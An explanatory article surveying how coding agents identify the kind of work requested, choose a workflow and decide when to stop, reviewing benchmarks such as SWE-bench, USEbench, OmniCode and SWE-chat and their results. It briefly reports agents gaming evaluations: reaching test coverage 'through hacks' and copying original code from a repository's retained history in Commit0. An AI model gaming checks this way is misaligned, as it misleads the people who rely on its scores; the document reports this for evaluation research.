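# How software engineering agents identify a task, choose a workflow and decide when they are finished

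## What must an agent decide when nobody names the task?

A software engineering agent, or coding agent, is a program that uses a language model to work on a software project. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and then chooses the next one. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, add features, write tests, restructure code and explain how a program works. Many early agents did only one of these jobs. An agent that does several must decide which job a developer wants, how to do it, and when it is finished.

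### How a coding agent works

The usual design goes back to *ReAct* (2022) by Yao, Zhao and colleagues, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, which is text for its own use and changes nothing in its environment. It then requests an action from a tool, which returns an observation. The tool was a small Wikipedia search interface in ReAct's question-answering tasks, and it is typically a shell or a file editor in a coding agent.

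Yao and colleagues write the model's context at step t as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which holds every observation o and action a so far. The model chooses its next action by a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). ReAct expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an action from L that returns no observation and only adds to the context for the next step. In the Wikipedia tasks, the model ended the run with the action `finish[answer]`, so it chose when to stop.

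A language model produces only text, so another program, called the harness, has to run the commands it writes. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a harness. They divide the harness into six parts: an interface that presents observations, a manager for the context, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for files and progress, and a layer for checks and permissions. The control loop contains the retry rules and the stopping criteria.

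Michael Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes one current harness in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the local environment and the user's request. The model responds with either a tool call or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times. The turn ends when the model sends a message instead, which may report completed work or contain a question for the user. The basic loop Bolin describes has no separate test of whether the work is complete.

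### Patches and hidden tests

A coding agent usually delivers its work as a patch, a set of changes to the files in a repository (a project's code and its history). *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) established the format researchers most often use to score patches. It pairs issues from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with the pull requests that resolved them. An issue is an entry in a project's public tracker, typically a bug report or a feature request. A pull request is a proposed change, and the maintainers had accepted each one used here.

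The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the human fix, and it must return a patch. A scoring program applies the patch and runs hidden tests, which the agent never sees. At least one is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes after the human fix. The others, a median of 51 per task, check that earlier behaviour still works. The task counts as resolved only if the patch applies and every test passes. Every issue is therefore treated as a request for a code change, whatever its writer intended.

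### Three decisions that designers used to make

Applis, Jiang and colleagues (2025) met this problem when they built USEbench, a benchmark that mixes repair, test writing and code generation, and set out to extend a repair agent to all of it. In *Unified Software Engineering agent as AI Software Engineer*, they write that the mixture reveals "inherent challenges regarding task-identification, workflow-configuration and measuring progress", and they single out end-criteria as the hard part of measuring progress.

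*Task identification* means working out what kind of work someone wants (the task type) from the request and the repository. *Workflow configuration* means choosing or assembling the workflow, the sequence of steps for the task, including any branches and loops. The *end-criterion* is the condition under which the work counts as finished. The agent must choose this condition and judge whether it has been met.

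An end-criterion defines when the work is finished, whereas a limit on effort ends the run even if the work is unfinished. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, an ordinary run ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. A user can instead set an end-criterion, such as a target score for a web page, and a limit, such as five tries. A second model then checks whether the criterion has been met each time the agent tries to stop.

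Specialised agents never faced these decisions, because their designers had already made them. AutoCodeRover (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2024) takes an issue and a codebase and returns a patch. It always works in two stages. First, a model searches the code for relevant classes and methods until it has enough context. Then another model writes the patch. If the patch is malformed or does not apply, the agent tries again, up to a preset number of times. The models make some choices, such as which method to look up next, but they never choose the kind of task. The paper's worked example is a feature request, and it goes through the same two stages as a bug would.

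A workflow designed for resolving issues works as long as the right answer is a patch. Applis and colleagues describe a later version of AutoCodeRover that first writes a test to reproduce the fault, then retrieves code, edits it and reviews the result. It stops when the reviewing component approves a patch or the run reaches a round limit. They point out that the reproduction and review steps are irrelevant to writing a test suite. Without the review step, the agent would stop only at the round limit.

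### One issue text, four tasks

Suppose someone gives an agent a repository and one line from its issue tracker, "parser crashes on empty input". The line describes a fault but does not specify what the agent should do about it. The person may want the agent to fix the parser, or only to explain why it crashes. They may also want a regression test, which guards against a fault, that will fail until a colleague fixes the parser. Or somebody may have already fixed the parser and forgotten to close the issue, in which case the code needs no change.

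| What the line calls for | First sensible step | Likely order after that | Sign that the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Run the parser on empty input and watch it crash | Trace the crash to its cause, edit the code, repeat the run, then run the project's existing tests | The crash is gone and the existing tests still pass |
| Failing regression test | Find the project's existing parser tests | Write a test in the same style, run it, read the failure message, leave the parser alone | The test fails now because of the reported crash, and will pass after a correct repair |
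| Explanation | Find the code that handles empty input | Run the parser, follow the data to the line that fails, look up the intended behaviour, write the answer | The answer covers the whole question and rests on what the program did when it ran |
| Nothing, because the fault is already fixed | Run the parser on empty input and see no crash | Find the change that fixed it, then try close variants such as an empty file | The agent has evidence that the fault is gone, and its patch leaves the code as it was |

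Even for the repair, the issue does not specify what the parser should do instead of crashing. It might return an empty result or raise a clear error. Hidden tests would accept whatever the maintainers chose, and the agent has to infer that choice from the documentation or neighbouring code. Stopping the crash is therefore weaker evidence of a correct repair than it seems.

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) turns the issues of SWE-bench into test-writing tasks. It counts a test as reproducing an issue if the test fails before the human fix and passes after it. A set of tests succeeds if at least one of them reproduces the issue and none fails on the fixed code. The agent can check that a test fails on the unfixed code, but it cannot check the rest because it has no access to the human fix. A test can also fail for a reason unrelated to the issue, such as a misspelt import,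 so the agent should read the failure message before it stops.

Mündler and colleagues turned existing repair agents into test writers by changing their instructions. The issue texts could stay the same because the wording of a bug report suits either task.

Issue trackers also contain requests for explanation. *SWE-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about whole repositories, bases its question types on questions people raised in GitHub issues and takes 12 of its 15 projects from SWE-bench. Hidden tests cannot score an explanation directly, so *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric, a list of yes-or-no checks that experts wrote for each question. An answer passes only if it meets every item. Answering these questions requires running the software and tracing data through it as well as reading the code, so an agent that named the faulty line of the parser without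 ever running the parser could fail.

The same benchmark also has a test-writing category, with a different completion criterion from SWT-Bench's. In this category, the agent's tests must pass on the working code, fail once the evaluators replace the code under test with an empty stub, and meet the required rubric items. So "write a test for the parser" can mean a test that should fail today or one that should pass, and an agent that has correctly identified the task as test writing still has to find out which.

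The last row of the table describes a stale report. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) pairs the same issue text with three states of a repository. In the novel state, the fault is present. In the partial state, somebody has applied a wrong or incomplete fix. In the resolved state, the correct fix is already in place, and the right outcome is a patch that changes no executable code, though the agent may still edit tests, comments and documentation. The agent can tell which state it is in only by inspecting the repository. The parser example would be in the partial state if someone had fixed the crash for an empty string but not for an empty file. An agent that tried only the string would then wrongly conclude that nothing remained to do.

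### How the decisions depend on one another

A mistake about the task type affects every later step, including the decision to stop. A repair is finished when the test passes, but a failing regression test is finished while the test still fails. Suppose the person wanted the failing test and the agent set out to repair the parser. It writes a test, edits the code, sees the test pass and reports success. Each step was sensible for a repair and the test passed as expected, so the agent has no sign that it delivered the wrong thing and changed a parser the person had not asked it to change.

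An agent that identifies the task type correctly can still choose a poor workflow or stop too early. It may know that it needs to make a repair but edit the code before it has seen the crash. It may also follow a good order of steps but stop once the crash is gone, without running the existing tests.

Evidence can also correct the agent's first reading of the task. In the table, the repair and the stale report begin with the same command, and the agent uses its output to tell them apart. If the parser crashes, the fault is present. If it does not crash, the report may be stale, or the reporter may have used a different kind of empty input. If the parser raises a deliberate error that an existing test expects, the behaviour is intended and the useful reply is probably an explanation. The agent can therefore begin work before it is sure of the task, as long as its early steps make sense under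 several readings and change nothing.

The agent can check the repository to find out whether the fault still exists, but running the parser won't show whether the person wants a repair, a test or an explanation. To learn that, the agent depends on the surrounding instructions, the project's usual practices, or asking the person.

An agent that loops through thought, action and observation can change course, because each observation enters the context from which the model chooses its next action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how runs differ by task: a question may need only context gathering, a bug fix cycles repeatedly through gathering context, acting and verifying, and a refactor (a restructuring that keeps behaviour the same) may need extensive verification. A fixed sequence of retrieval and patch writing does not allow a change of course. If the agent finds that the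 parser no longer crashes, for example, the sequence has no branch that ends in an empty patch. The loop's design permits a model to revise a mistaken first reading, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Most of these decisions can't be seen in a final score. As a SWE-bench task, the parser issue is scored only as resolved or not resolved. An agent fails if it takes the issue for a question and writes a fine explanation, if it recognises the repair but edits the wrong function, or if it stops with a good fix half written. Gloaguen and colleagues count an empty patch on an already repaired parser as correct abstention, but the patch alone does not show whether the agent established that the fault was gone or gave up. To find out which decision went wrong, a researcher has to check the record of the run for whether the agent ever gave the parser an empty input, what it did after reading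 the output, and what it had checked by the time it stopped.

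## Do benchmarks that mix task types really hide the type?

A benchmark can measure task identification only if the agent has to work out the type of each task for itself. USEbench mixes several types of task, but Applis and colleagues told the agents the type of each one in their experiments. The scores therefore measure how well an agent does a task when it already knows the type.

### What USEbench contains

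USEbench covers six types of task. Applis and colleagues took the repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers checked for ambiguous or unsolvable issues. The regression-test tasks come from a smaller edition of SWT-Bench. For code generation they used REPOCOD, which deletes the body of a method in a real project, and the agent must rewrite it from the documentation. They also derived a new dataset, REPOTEST, from REPOCOD. REPOTEST deletes a method's tests instead, and the agent must write tests that run the whole method.

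Two other types combine these. A partial-fix task pairs a SWE-bench issue with a patch that looked promising in an earlier run but failed. A feature task requires new code and tests for it.

The table lists the size of each set, the condition for solving a task, and the share of tasks that each of two agents solved in a single attempt. Applis and colleagues built USEagent, a general agent, from AutoCodeRover. They ran CodeActAgent, a general-purpose agent from the OpenHands project, for comparison.

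| Task type | Source | Tasks | Condition for solving a task | USEagent | CodeActAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | The test suite passes | 45.6% | 38.4% |
| Regression test | SWT-Bench Lite | 298 | The new tests run every line that the developers' fix changed | 40.3% | 28.4% |
| Method body | REPOCOD Lite | 200 | The test suite passes | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| Tests for a method | REPOTEST Lite | 173 | The new tests run every line of the method | 31.8% | 26.0% |
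| Partial fix | SWETRY | 100 | The test suite passes | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Feature with tests | REPOFEAT | 46 | Code coverage, along with a hidden test suite | No result | No result |

The six sets add up to 1,317 tasks, but the results cover only 1,271. Applis and colleagues leave out the 46 feature tasks and give no reason. Feature tasks are the only kind that always require both code and tests, so a single type name describes them least well.

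For regression tests, USEbench replaces SWT-Bench's fail-then-pass condition with coverage, meaning which lines the tests run. A test can run a line without checking its result, and Applis and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reach full coverage through hacks. They chose coverage for lack of a better measure.

All the types share one interface. Each project sits in a container, an isolated environment with the software the project needs, and the agent reads files and runs commands there in the same way whatever the task, so it cannot infer the type from its tools. The documentation for the code, nus-apr's *Unified Software Engineering Benchmark (USE-Bench)*, gives an example in which a program passes a task identifier and a shell command to a runner, which uses the identifier to select the code for the right dataset. The identifier begins with the name of the source dataset, such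 as `swe` for a repair or `repocod` for a method body, so a harness that copied it into the prompt would accidentally reveal the type.

### What the agents received

Applis and colleagues write in their introduction that the agents receive only access to the project and a description, such as a bug report or a method's documentation. Two later passages contradict this. When they explain USEagent's design, they refer to a task description that "mentions the task type in natural language". For CodeActAgent, they wrote a separate prompt template for each type, "incorporating both the task type and task description".

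The later passages are easier to believe because they describe the set-up in detail and because the agent would have needed some label to tell many of the tasks apart. Of the 1,271 scored tasks, 798 (63%) are repairs or regression tests, and both kinds start from SWE-bench issues. An agent given only the bug report would have had to guess which of the two to do. USEagent does not seem to have been guessing, since it usually began a repair by reproducing the fault and a regression test by looking for existing tests.

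Some of the other tasks would need a label less. Documentation above an empty method is a strong hint that somebody wants the method written. It helps to separate three degrees of labelling:

- **Type stated.** The prompt names the work, as in "write a test that reproduces this crash, and leave the parser alone".
- **Type implied.** Nobody names the work, but the wording or the attached material points to it. A question calls for an answer, and a list of style warnings calls for a clean-up.
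- **Type absent.** The text fits several types equally well, as "parser crashes on empty input" does.

The degree to which a task's type is revealed depends on everything the model receives. A dataset may contain only issue texts, but a harness may wrap each one in a template that names the job. Both agents in the USEbench experiments were told the type. Without the templates, tasks involving method bodies and partial fixes would still imply their type, while repair and regression-test tasks would drop to the lowest degree.

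Prompts that state the task type can also differ in how much guidance they give. Applis and colleagues' two remarks establish that the prompts contained the type, but a template might only name the type or also list every step of the work. An agent given every step doesn't have to identify the type or choose a workflow.

### How to read the USEbench scores

Overall, USEagent solved 423 tasks (33.3%) and CodeActAgent solved 340 (26.8%). Both agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the percentages reflect an earlier generation of models.

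Repairs make up 39% of the scored tasks and more than half of USEagent's successes, so they strongly affect the overall scores. If the five task types had equal weight, USEagent would score about 26% and CodeActAgent about 21%. USEagent solved 83 more tasks than CodeActAgent, and 71 of those came from repairs and regression tests. It solved only one more task on method bodies and one more on partial fixes.

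Applis and colleagues also gave both agents five attempts at each of 295 randomly sampled tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The scores rose to 49.5% for USEagent and 44.1% for CodeActAgent. When writing tests for a method, the two agents tied at 42.5%, so USEagent's single-attempt lead on those tasks may have been partly due to luck or to slips that a retry corrects.

The prompt stated the task type, so the 6.0% on method bodies does not reflect a failure to recognise the task. The agent knew what to write but got details wrong. Many of the failed solutions passed most of the hidden tests but missed a few edge cases.

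AutoCodeRover, which can only do repairs, solved 46.2% of the repair tasks, against 45.6% for USEagent with the same model. USEagent, the more general agent, did almost as well, with a gap of about three tasks in 500. But it was told that the tasks were repairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse it would have done if it had had to identify the task type itself.

Newer models have moved well past these figures. Two of the datasets, SWE-bench Verified and SWT-Bench, also belong to the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that the developers of OpenHands launched in January 2026. OpenHands (2026) chose five categories from statistics on how people used its cloud service, and found one dataset for each:

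- issue resolution, with SWE-bench Verified
- testing, with SWT-Bench
- greenfield development, which means building software from scratch, with Commit0
- front-end development, with a filtered version of SWE-bench Multimodal
- information gathering, with GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.

About three months later, Michelini and Neubig reported in *The OpenHands Index* that issue resolution was competitive, with many models getting good results. The models differed more on testing tasks, where Claude models were far ahead. GPT models led in information gathering. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall result at that point, but by 2 June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with an average of 71.9 across the five categories.

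High scores on the repair dataset have become hard to interpret. OpenAI created the SWE-bench Verified subset, but its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported flawed tests and signs that models had seen the tasks during training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken.

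Contamination matters for task identification as well as for repair. If a model was trained on an issue and its accepted fix, its training data also showed what kind of change the maintainers made. Even with the label removed, the model might use memorised information to treat the issue as a repair. Applis and colleagues checked a sample of 218 passing solutions and found only three that were memorised. But they compared patches with the developers' own, so their check would miss cases where a model had memorised the kind of change and generated a different patch.

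### How other benchmarks word their tasks

*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of a mixed benchmark that names the type of each task. It has 1,794 tasks in Python, Java and C++, of four types: bug fixing, test writing, responding to code review, and fixing style violations. The prompts in the appendix contain much more than the issue description, though the paper makes bug fixing sound unlabelled by saying that the agent receives that description as its task.

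Under the bug-fixing prompt, the agent should make minimal changes to non-test files and follow five steps: read the relevant code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, rerun the script to confirm the fix, and think about edge cases. The test-writing prompt includes the same kind of problem description, but the agent should write a test that reproduces the problem and must not change any other code. Its final steps are to delete the script and keep only the test. Each prompt therefore specifies the task type, the workflow and much of the criterion for finishing before the agent opens a file.

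The code-review prompt implies the task type but lists a workflow for fixing bugs. Sonwane and colleagues generated faulty patches with language models, had another model review each one, and asked the agent to correct the patch using the review. The instructions are nearly the same as those for bug fixing, including the script that reproduces the error. Only the faulty patch and the review in the task text identify the job as review work.

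*SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) covers more types, and its requests reveal the type less consistently. The researchers began with coding discussions from GitHub and Stack Overflow. A language model tagged each discussion with a type of work, and the researchers refined the tags over five rounds, down to eight types. They then built 2,000 tasks, mostly from GitHub pull requests. Another model wrote the requests for test writing and explanation. The test-writing requests state the type, as in "Generate unit tests to verify the correctness of the following patch", while the explanation requests only imply it, as in "Which functionality does this change affect?"

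The distinction between new features, enhancements and bug fixes comes closer to being hidden. Xu and colleagues sorted tasks into these types by what the accepted patch did, and an agent never sees that patch. For example, a report that a parser rejects some input might have led to a bug fix in one project and an enhancement in another. But the agent has little to gain from telling the types apart, because all three call for a patch that passes the tests.

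SWE Atlas uses rubrics to help score explanations and tests. Its explanation tasks are phrased as questions, so the form of the request indicates the task type. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* combines 124 of these questions with a set of software engineering tasks and a set of terminal tasks, each worth a third of the total. An agent that answered every question with a patch would do badly on a third of that index, but few agents are likely to mistake a question about code for a request to change it.

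The OpenHands Index mixes task types only on its leaderboard, because each category has its own dataset and evaluation harness. The announcements do not include the prompts' wording, but SWE-bench and SWT-Bench share their issue texts, so the harnesses have to add something that indicates whether the agent should write a fix or a test.

An agent can also learn more from the repository than the designers intended. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) describes this problem in Commit0, a benchmark that removes most of a project's code and has the agent rewrite it. The containers still held the project's full history, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. After the developers removed the history, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 62.5% to 50.0%. All the listed scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests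 that the set has only 16 projects and that GPT-5.2-Codex's drop represents two of them. MiniMax M2.5's large drop is hard to attribute to chance, but the smaller drops could partly be noise.

A benchmark designed to hide the task type would also have to keep agents from seeing later commits. A later commit that adds a test file, for instance, would show an agent that the maintainers wanted a test.

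### Why one model's scores differ between types

Even when the prompt states the task type, a model can do well on one type and badly on another. In Sonwane and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the SWE-agent harness fixed 68.9% of the Python bugs and succeeded on 67.9% of the review tasks. It scored 61.2% on style but only 14.6% on test writing. Because the prompt spelled out the job, the low test-writing score more likely reflects weak ability than a misunderstanding of the task.

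Much of the gap comes from the scoring. In OmniCode, a set of tests succeeds only if it passes on the correct fix and fails on every one of several plausible but wrong fixes. On C++ tasks, this requirement lowered the model DeepSeek-V3.1's score for the same tests from 43.8% to 25.0%. Style tasks are scored more leniently. The agent earns partial credit for each violation it removes, minus any it introduces, as long as the project's tests still pass.

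The budget also affects the difference between task types. Sonwane and colleagues allowed two dollars per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a patch for 94.1% of the Python bugs but only 60.4% of the test-writing tasks. When it did produce a patch, it succeeded on 73.2% of the bugs and 24.2% of the test-writing tasks. That gap is still large, but part of the overall difference in success rates comes from runs that ended before the agent produced a patch.

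SWE-Compass shows the same difficulty across eight types. The table gives Xu and colleagues' results for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, in two harnesses.

| Task type | What the score measures | SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | Share of tasks solved | 16.5 | 21.2 |
| Enhancement | Share of tasks solved | 32.1 | 31.7 |
| Bug fix | Share of tasks solved | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Refactoring | Share of tasks solved | 28.2 | 25.9 |
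| Performance | Share of tasks where the code passes its test in under 80% of the original time | 32.8 | 24.9 |
| Explanation | Share of checklist points that a model acting as judge accepts | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Test writing | Share of code lines that the tests run | 25.0 | 28.4 |
| Configuration and deployment | Share of tasks solved | 51.0 | 65.5 |

The 56.8 for explanation is an average share of checklist points, so an answer that covers half of the points earns half of the credit. Under SWE Atlas's all-or-nothing rule, the same answer would fail. The score therefore does not mean that the model answered more than half of the questions correctly, and comparing it with the bug-fixing score in this table is weak evidence of which task is harder for the model.

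Comparisons within a row are safer. Switching from SWE-agent to Claude Code raised the model's score on configuration by 14.5 points, lowered its score on performance by 7.9, and hardly changed its score on bug fixing. The harness affects some kinds of work much more than others, so these scores reflect both the model and the harness.

Success rates can differ between task types even when success means the same thing for each. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, OpenAI estimated in November 2026 how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. The length of the work may explain some of the difference, since the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but 35% of those that would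 take four to eight.

Success on repairs also predicts some skills better than others. Across the five models that Sonwane and colleagues compared, bug-fixing scores correlated closely with review scores (0.92 on average over the three languages), less closely with test-writing scores (0.76) and least with style scores (0.51). A leaderboard for repairs alone would therefore be a poor guide to which model should fix style problems. Five models are too few for precise figures, but the order makes sense because OmniCode's review tasks are repairs with an extra hint.

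### What a run without the label would add

To measure task identification directly, a researcher would run the same tasks twice, once with the type in the prompt and once without it. Let *g* be the share of tasks the agent solves when the prompt gives the type, and *w* the share it solves when the prompt withholds it. Suppose that a wrong reading of the type always leads to failure, and that the tasks whose type the agent recognises are no easier than the rest. Then

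*w* = *p* × *g*,

where *p* is the share of tasks whose type the agent identifies correctly. An agent with *g* = 40% and *w* = 30% would have recognised three tasks in four. Applis and colleagues report only *g*, and their scores are compatible with any value of *p*. USEagent's 40.3% on regression tests could come from an agent that would recognise every such task unaided, or from one that would take them all for repairs.

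In OmniCode, Sonwane and colleagues gave an agent the same problems with and without a faulty patch and its review. In Java, the agent solved 15 problems only with the review and 4 only without it. In Python, the figures were 22 and 20, so the benefit was slight. Both versions used almost the same instructions, and the agent knew in both that it had to change the code. The experiment therefore measures the value of extra information about the solution, not the effect of hiding the task type.

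Records of failed runs could also show how often agents do the wrong kind of work, but the published categories are too broad. Xu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to sort 600 failed SWE-agent runs from each of three models by cause. Between 30% and 34% of the failures fell under misread requirements. That category includes confusing one type of problem with another, but also choosing the wrong files, misjudging how serious a problem is and missing its root cause. A researcher would have to split the category to count only the first kind of error.

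Removing the label from existing tasks would also create a scoring problem. If an agent receives only "parser crashes on empty input" and repairs the parser, a scorer that requires a failing test will mark this as an error, even though nothing in the input favoured a test over a repair. The score reflects identification only if the agent can infer the task type from other evidence, such as a project guideline that every bug report should first get a failing test. Without such evidence, the benchmark would have to accept either result or give the agent someone to ask.

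## How clearly do real requests say what kind of work is wanted?

Many requests in recorded real sessions do not call for a patch, and developers often switch between kinds of work within a session. An agent therefore has to identify the task more often than in benchmarks, and usually from less text.

### What developers ask for

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, containing more than 229,000 prompts, from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that logs each session and had chosen to publish the logs. A language model gave each prompt one label for its main intent, without access to the rest of the conversation.

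| Main intent | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Understand existing code or behaviour | 18.2% |
| Version control, such as saving or merging changes | 12.6% |
| Create new code | 12.1% |
| Debug, which covers both diagnosing a fault and fixing it | 12.1% |
| Refactor, write tests or connect systems | 13.5% together |
| Other | 31.5% |

The most common specific reason developers prompt an agent is to understand code, so an agent that answered every prompt with a patch would often do the wrong kind of work. In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the code that went into the project and used the agent only for other help.

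A "debug" request can ask for the cause of a problem or for a repair, and a report like "parser crashes on empty input" doesn't specify which. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) separates these requests. It sorts about 14,000 messages from 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming editors into 16 task types. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%, while those two types cover 93.8% of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. In sessions with at least three messages, 9.7% of messages were general programming questions and 6.1% were questions about the project's own code. Developers also asked for plans, reviews, refactoring and commands to be run.

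Some developers don't state what kind of work they want, so Slinko and colleagues had to choose a default. They told their classifier to treat a bare stack trace, the printed record of where a program failed, as a request for a fix. That is sensible, but a developer who pastes a stack trace may only want to know what it means.

Such messages are common. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled 74,998 messages that developers sent to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, allowing several labels per message. About 24% of all messages reported a failure, and about 17% of all messages did so with no label from any other category. Some of these may include a brief "fix this". Others, such as "table doesn't update until I refresh", are like the parser report in describing a fault without saying what work is wanted.

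Other messages contain several requests. About 30% had more than one label, while only 5.9% were requests for something entirely new. Developers also set limits, as in "only analyze; do not modify the code". Adding that instruction to a bug report turns what looks like a request for a repair into a request for an explanation. An agent that looked only for the main request could miss the instruction.

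The mix of request types varies with the developers and the labels used. When Slinko and colleagues ran their classifier on a sample from SWE-chat, running commands and planning dominated the longer sessions. Baumann and colleagues had no label for either, so some of those prompts probably ended up under "other". Their sample also over-represents early adopters of one logging tool, and the tool's own repository supplied about 16% of the sessions. The shares are good evidence that requests vary, but they don't reliably show how often developers in general want each kind of work.

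### When the type changes during a session

Slinko and colleagues describe a collection of sessions by its *Task Flow*, which consists of three distributions: session length, the task type of each message, and the transitions between task types from one message to the next. About half of the JetBrains sessions had a single message. A third had at least three, and the longest tenth had around eight or more. A session that opened with a feature request often continued with a question about existing behaviour, a planning step and a request for review.

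An agent has to identify the task again as the conversation continues. Suppose a developer writes "fix the crash on empty input", and the agent makes the parser return an empty list. The developer then writes "why not raise an error?" This may be a question about the design or a polite request to change it. An agent that still treats the task as a repair might edit the code when the developer only wanted an explanation.

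Even a low error rate adds up over a long session. If an agent misread 3% of messages and the errors were independent, about 26% of ten-message sessions would contain at least one misread message.

Earlier messages can also make a later one clearer. "Fix it" is vague on its own, but a preceding test failure can show what needs fixing. Opening messages in the JetBrains sessions averaged 30.7 words, and later ones 16 to 19, so developers seem to rely on what they have already written. The agent has to use the earlier context without assuming that the type of work is still the same.

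Developers' interruptions often come when an agent is switching from planning to editing. In SWE-chat, the tool call that ends planning made up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns (one user message and the agent's work in response) that users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues infer that users saw the finished plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code.

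To bring such sessions into a benchmark, Slinko and colleagues built SWE-TaskFlow from 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks. They split each issue into three messages and added questions about the repository to 255 of the tasks. They then measured how closely the result matched the longer JetBrains sessions:

TFAS = 100 × (*S*ₗ × *S*ₜ × *S*ᵣ)^(1/3)

The three *S* values compare session lengths, task types and transitions. Each is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, so each value ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match. Splitting the issues gave a score of 59.6, and adding the questions in well-chosen places raised it to 77.8. The original one-message tasks scored 0 because the target includes only sessions with three or more messages.

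Splitting the issues roughly doubled the agents' costs but did not consistently change how many tasks they solved. Four models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of the added questions correctly. These results show that agents can handle a mixture of questions and code changes, but they provide little evidence about whether agents can recognise a switch between the two, because every added message is phrased as a question. The benchmark also has no dedicated turns for planning or code review, which are hard to score automatically.

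### How much a request leaves out

A request can name the type of work and still omit most of what the agent needs. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real opening requests from SWE-chat, all for actionable work, with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. A language model marked the information in each text.

For a bug, the categories of information were the observed failure, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, environment details, and additional information such as links and dates. For a feature, they were the requested feature, the motivation and additional information. Of the real requests, 88% contained only the problem statement (the observed failure or requested feature), with or without additional information, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems.

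Real requests may be at least as clear as benchmark problems about the type of work wanted. One of Kim and colleagues' examples is "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." It leaves out the desired behaviour, but "fix it" makes the type of work clear. About half of the real requests contained an instruction like this, whereas about 89% of the benchmark problems were written as statements. SWT-Bench illustrates that even a detailed bug report can be the basis for either a repair or a test.

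Kim and colleagues built 381 task families, 192 for bugs and 189 for features, to measure the effect of missing information. They started with 403 benchmark problems that contained every kind of information and removed 22 after quality checks. The tasks in a family share the same repository and accepted human fix, and differ only in their wording and the information they include. The researchers could therefore remove one piece of information and see how many fewer tasks a model solved.

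Seven models first received requests that matched the real ones in style and content. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average drop was larger for bugs (9.1 points) than for features (3.7). The tests left out the strongest models of the time, which might infer more from the repository.

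They then varied the wording and the information separately for four of the models. The table gives the average share of tasks those four solved.

| What the request contains | Bugs | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 56.2% | 44.2% |
| All the same information in a casual style | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| Problem statement, with desired behaviour for bugs or motivation for features | 54.4% | 43.0% |
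| Problem statement alone | 46.4% | 39.6% |

Casual wording did not significantly affect any model's score. For bugs, removing the additional information, the environment and the reproduction steps lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, and all four models did clearly worse.

This fits the parser example, where reproducing the crash does not reveal what the parser should do instead.

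The evidence that motivation matters is weaker. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash had a clear drop, of 7.1 points. The drops of 1.8 to 2.8 points for the other three models could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that motivation matters less because a feature request already describes the desired behaviour.

The lower scores on RealSWE show that an agent can know it has to make a repair and still not know what the repaired program should do. They are not evidence that agents mistook the task type, because every task in RealSWE calls for a code change.

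### Naming the type and acting on it

A language model can fairly easily identify the type of work from a well-written text. Kim and colleagues checked a sample of 100 labels from GPT-5.4 against human judgement and found that it had distinguished bugs from features with an accuracy of 0.95. But it had only two classes to choose from, and the texts were detailed benchmark problems.

Short prompts and finer categories make it harder to tell what kind of work is wanted. Baumann and colleagues tested eleven models on classifying 100 SWE-chat prompts by intent, with eight possible intents, and the best model reached an accuracy of 76%. Two people independently labelled 90 of the prompts and agreed on 75.6% of them. In the Task Flow study, which used 16 types, pairs of models agreed on 76.1% of labels on average.

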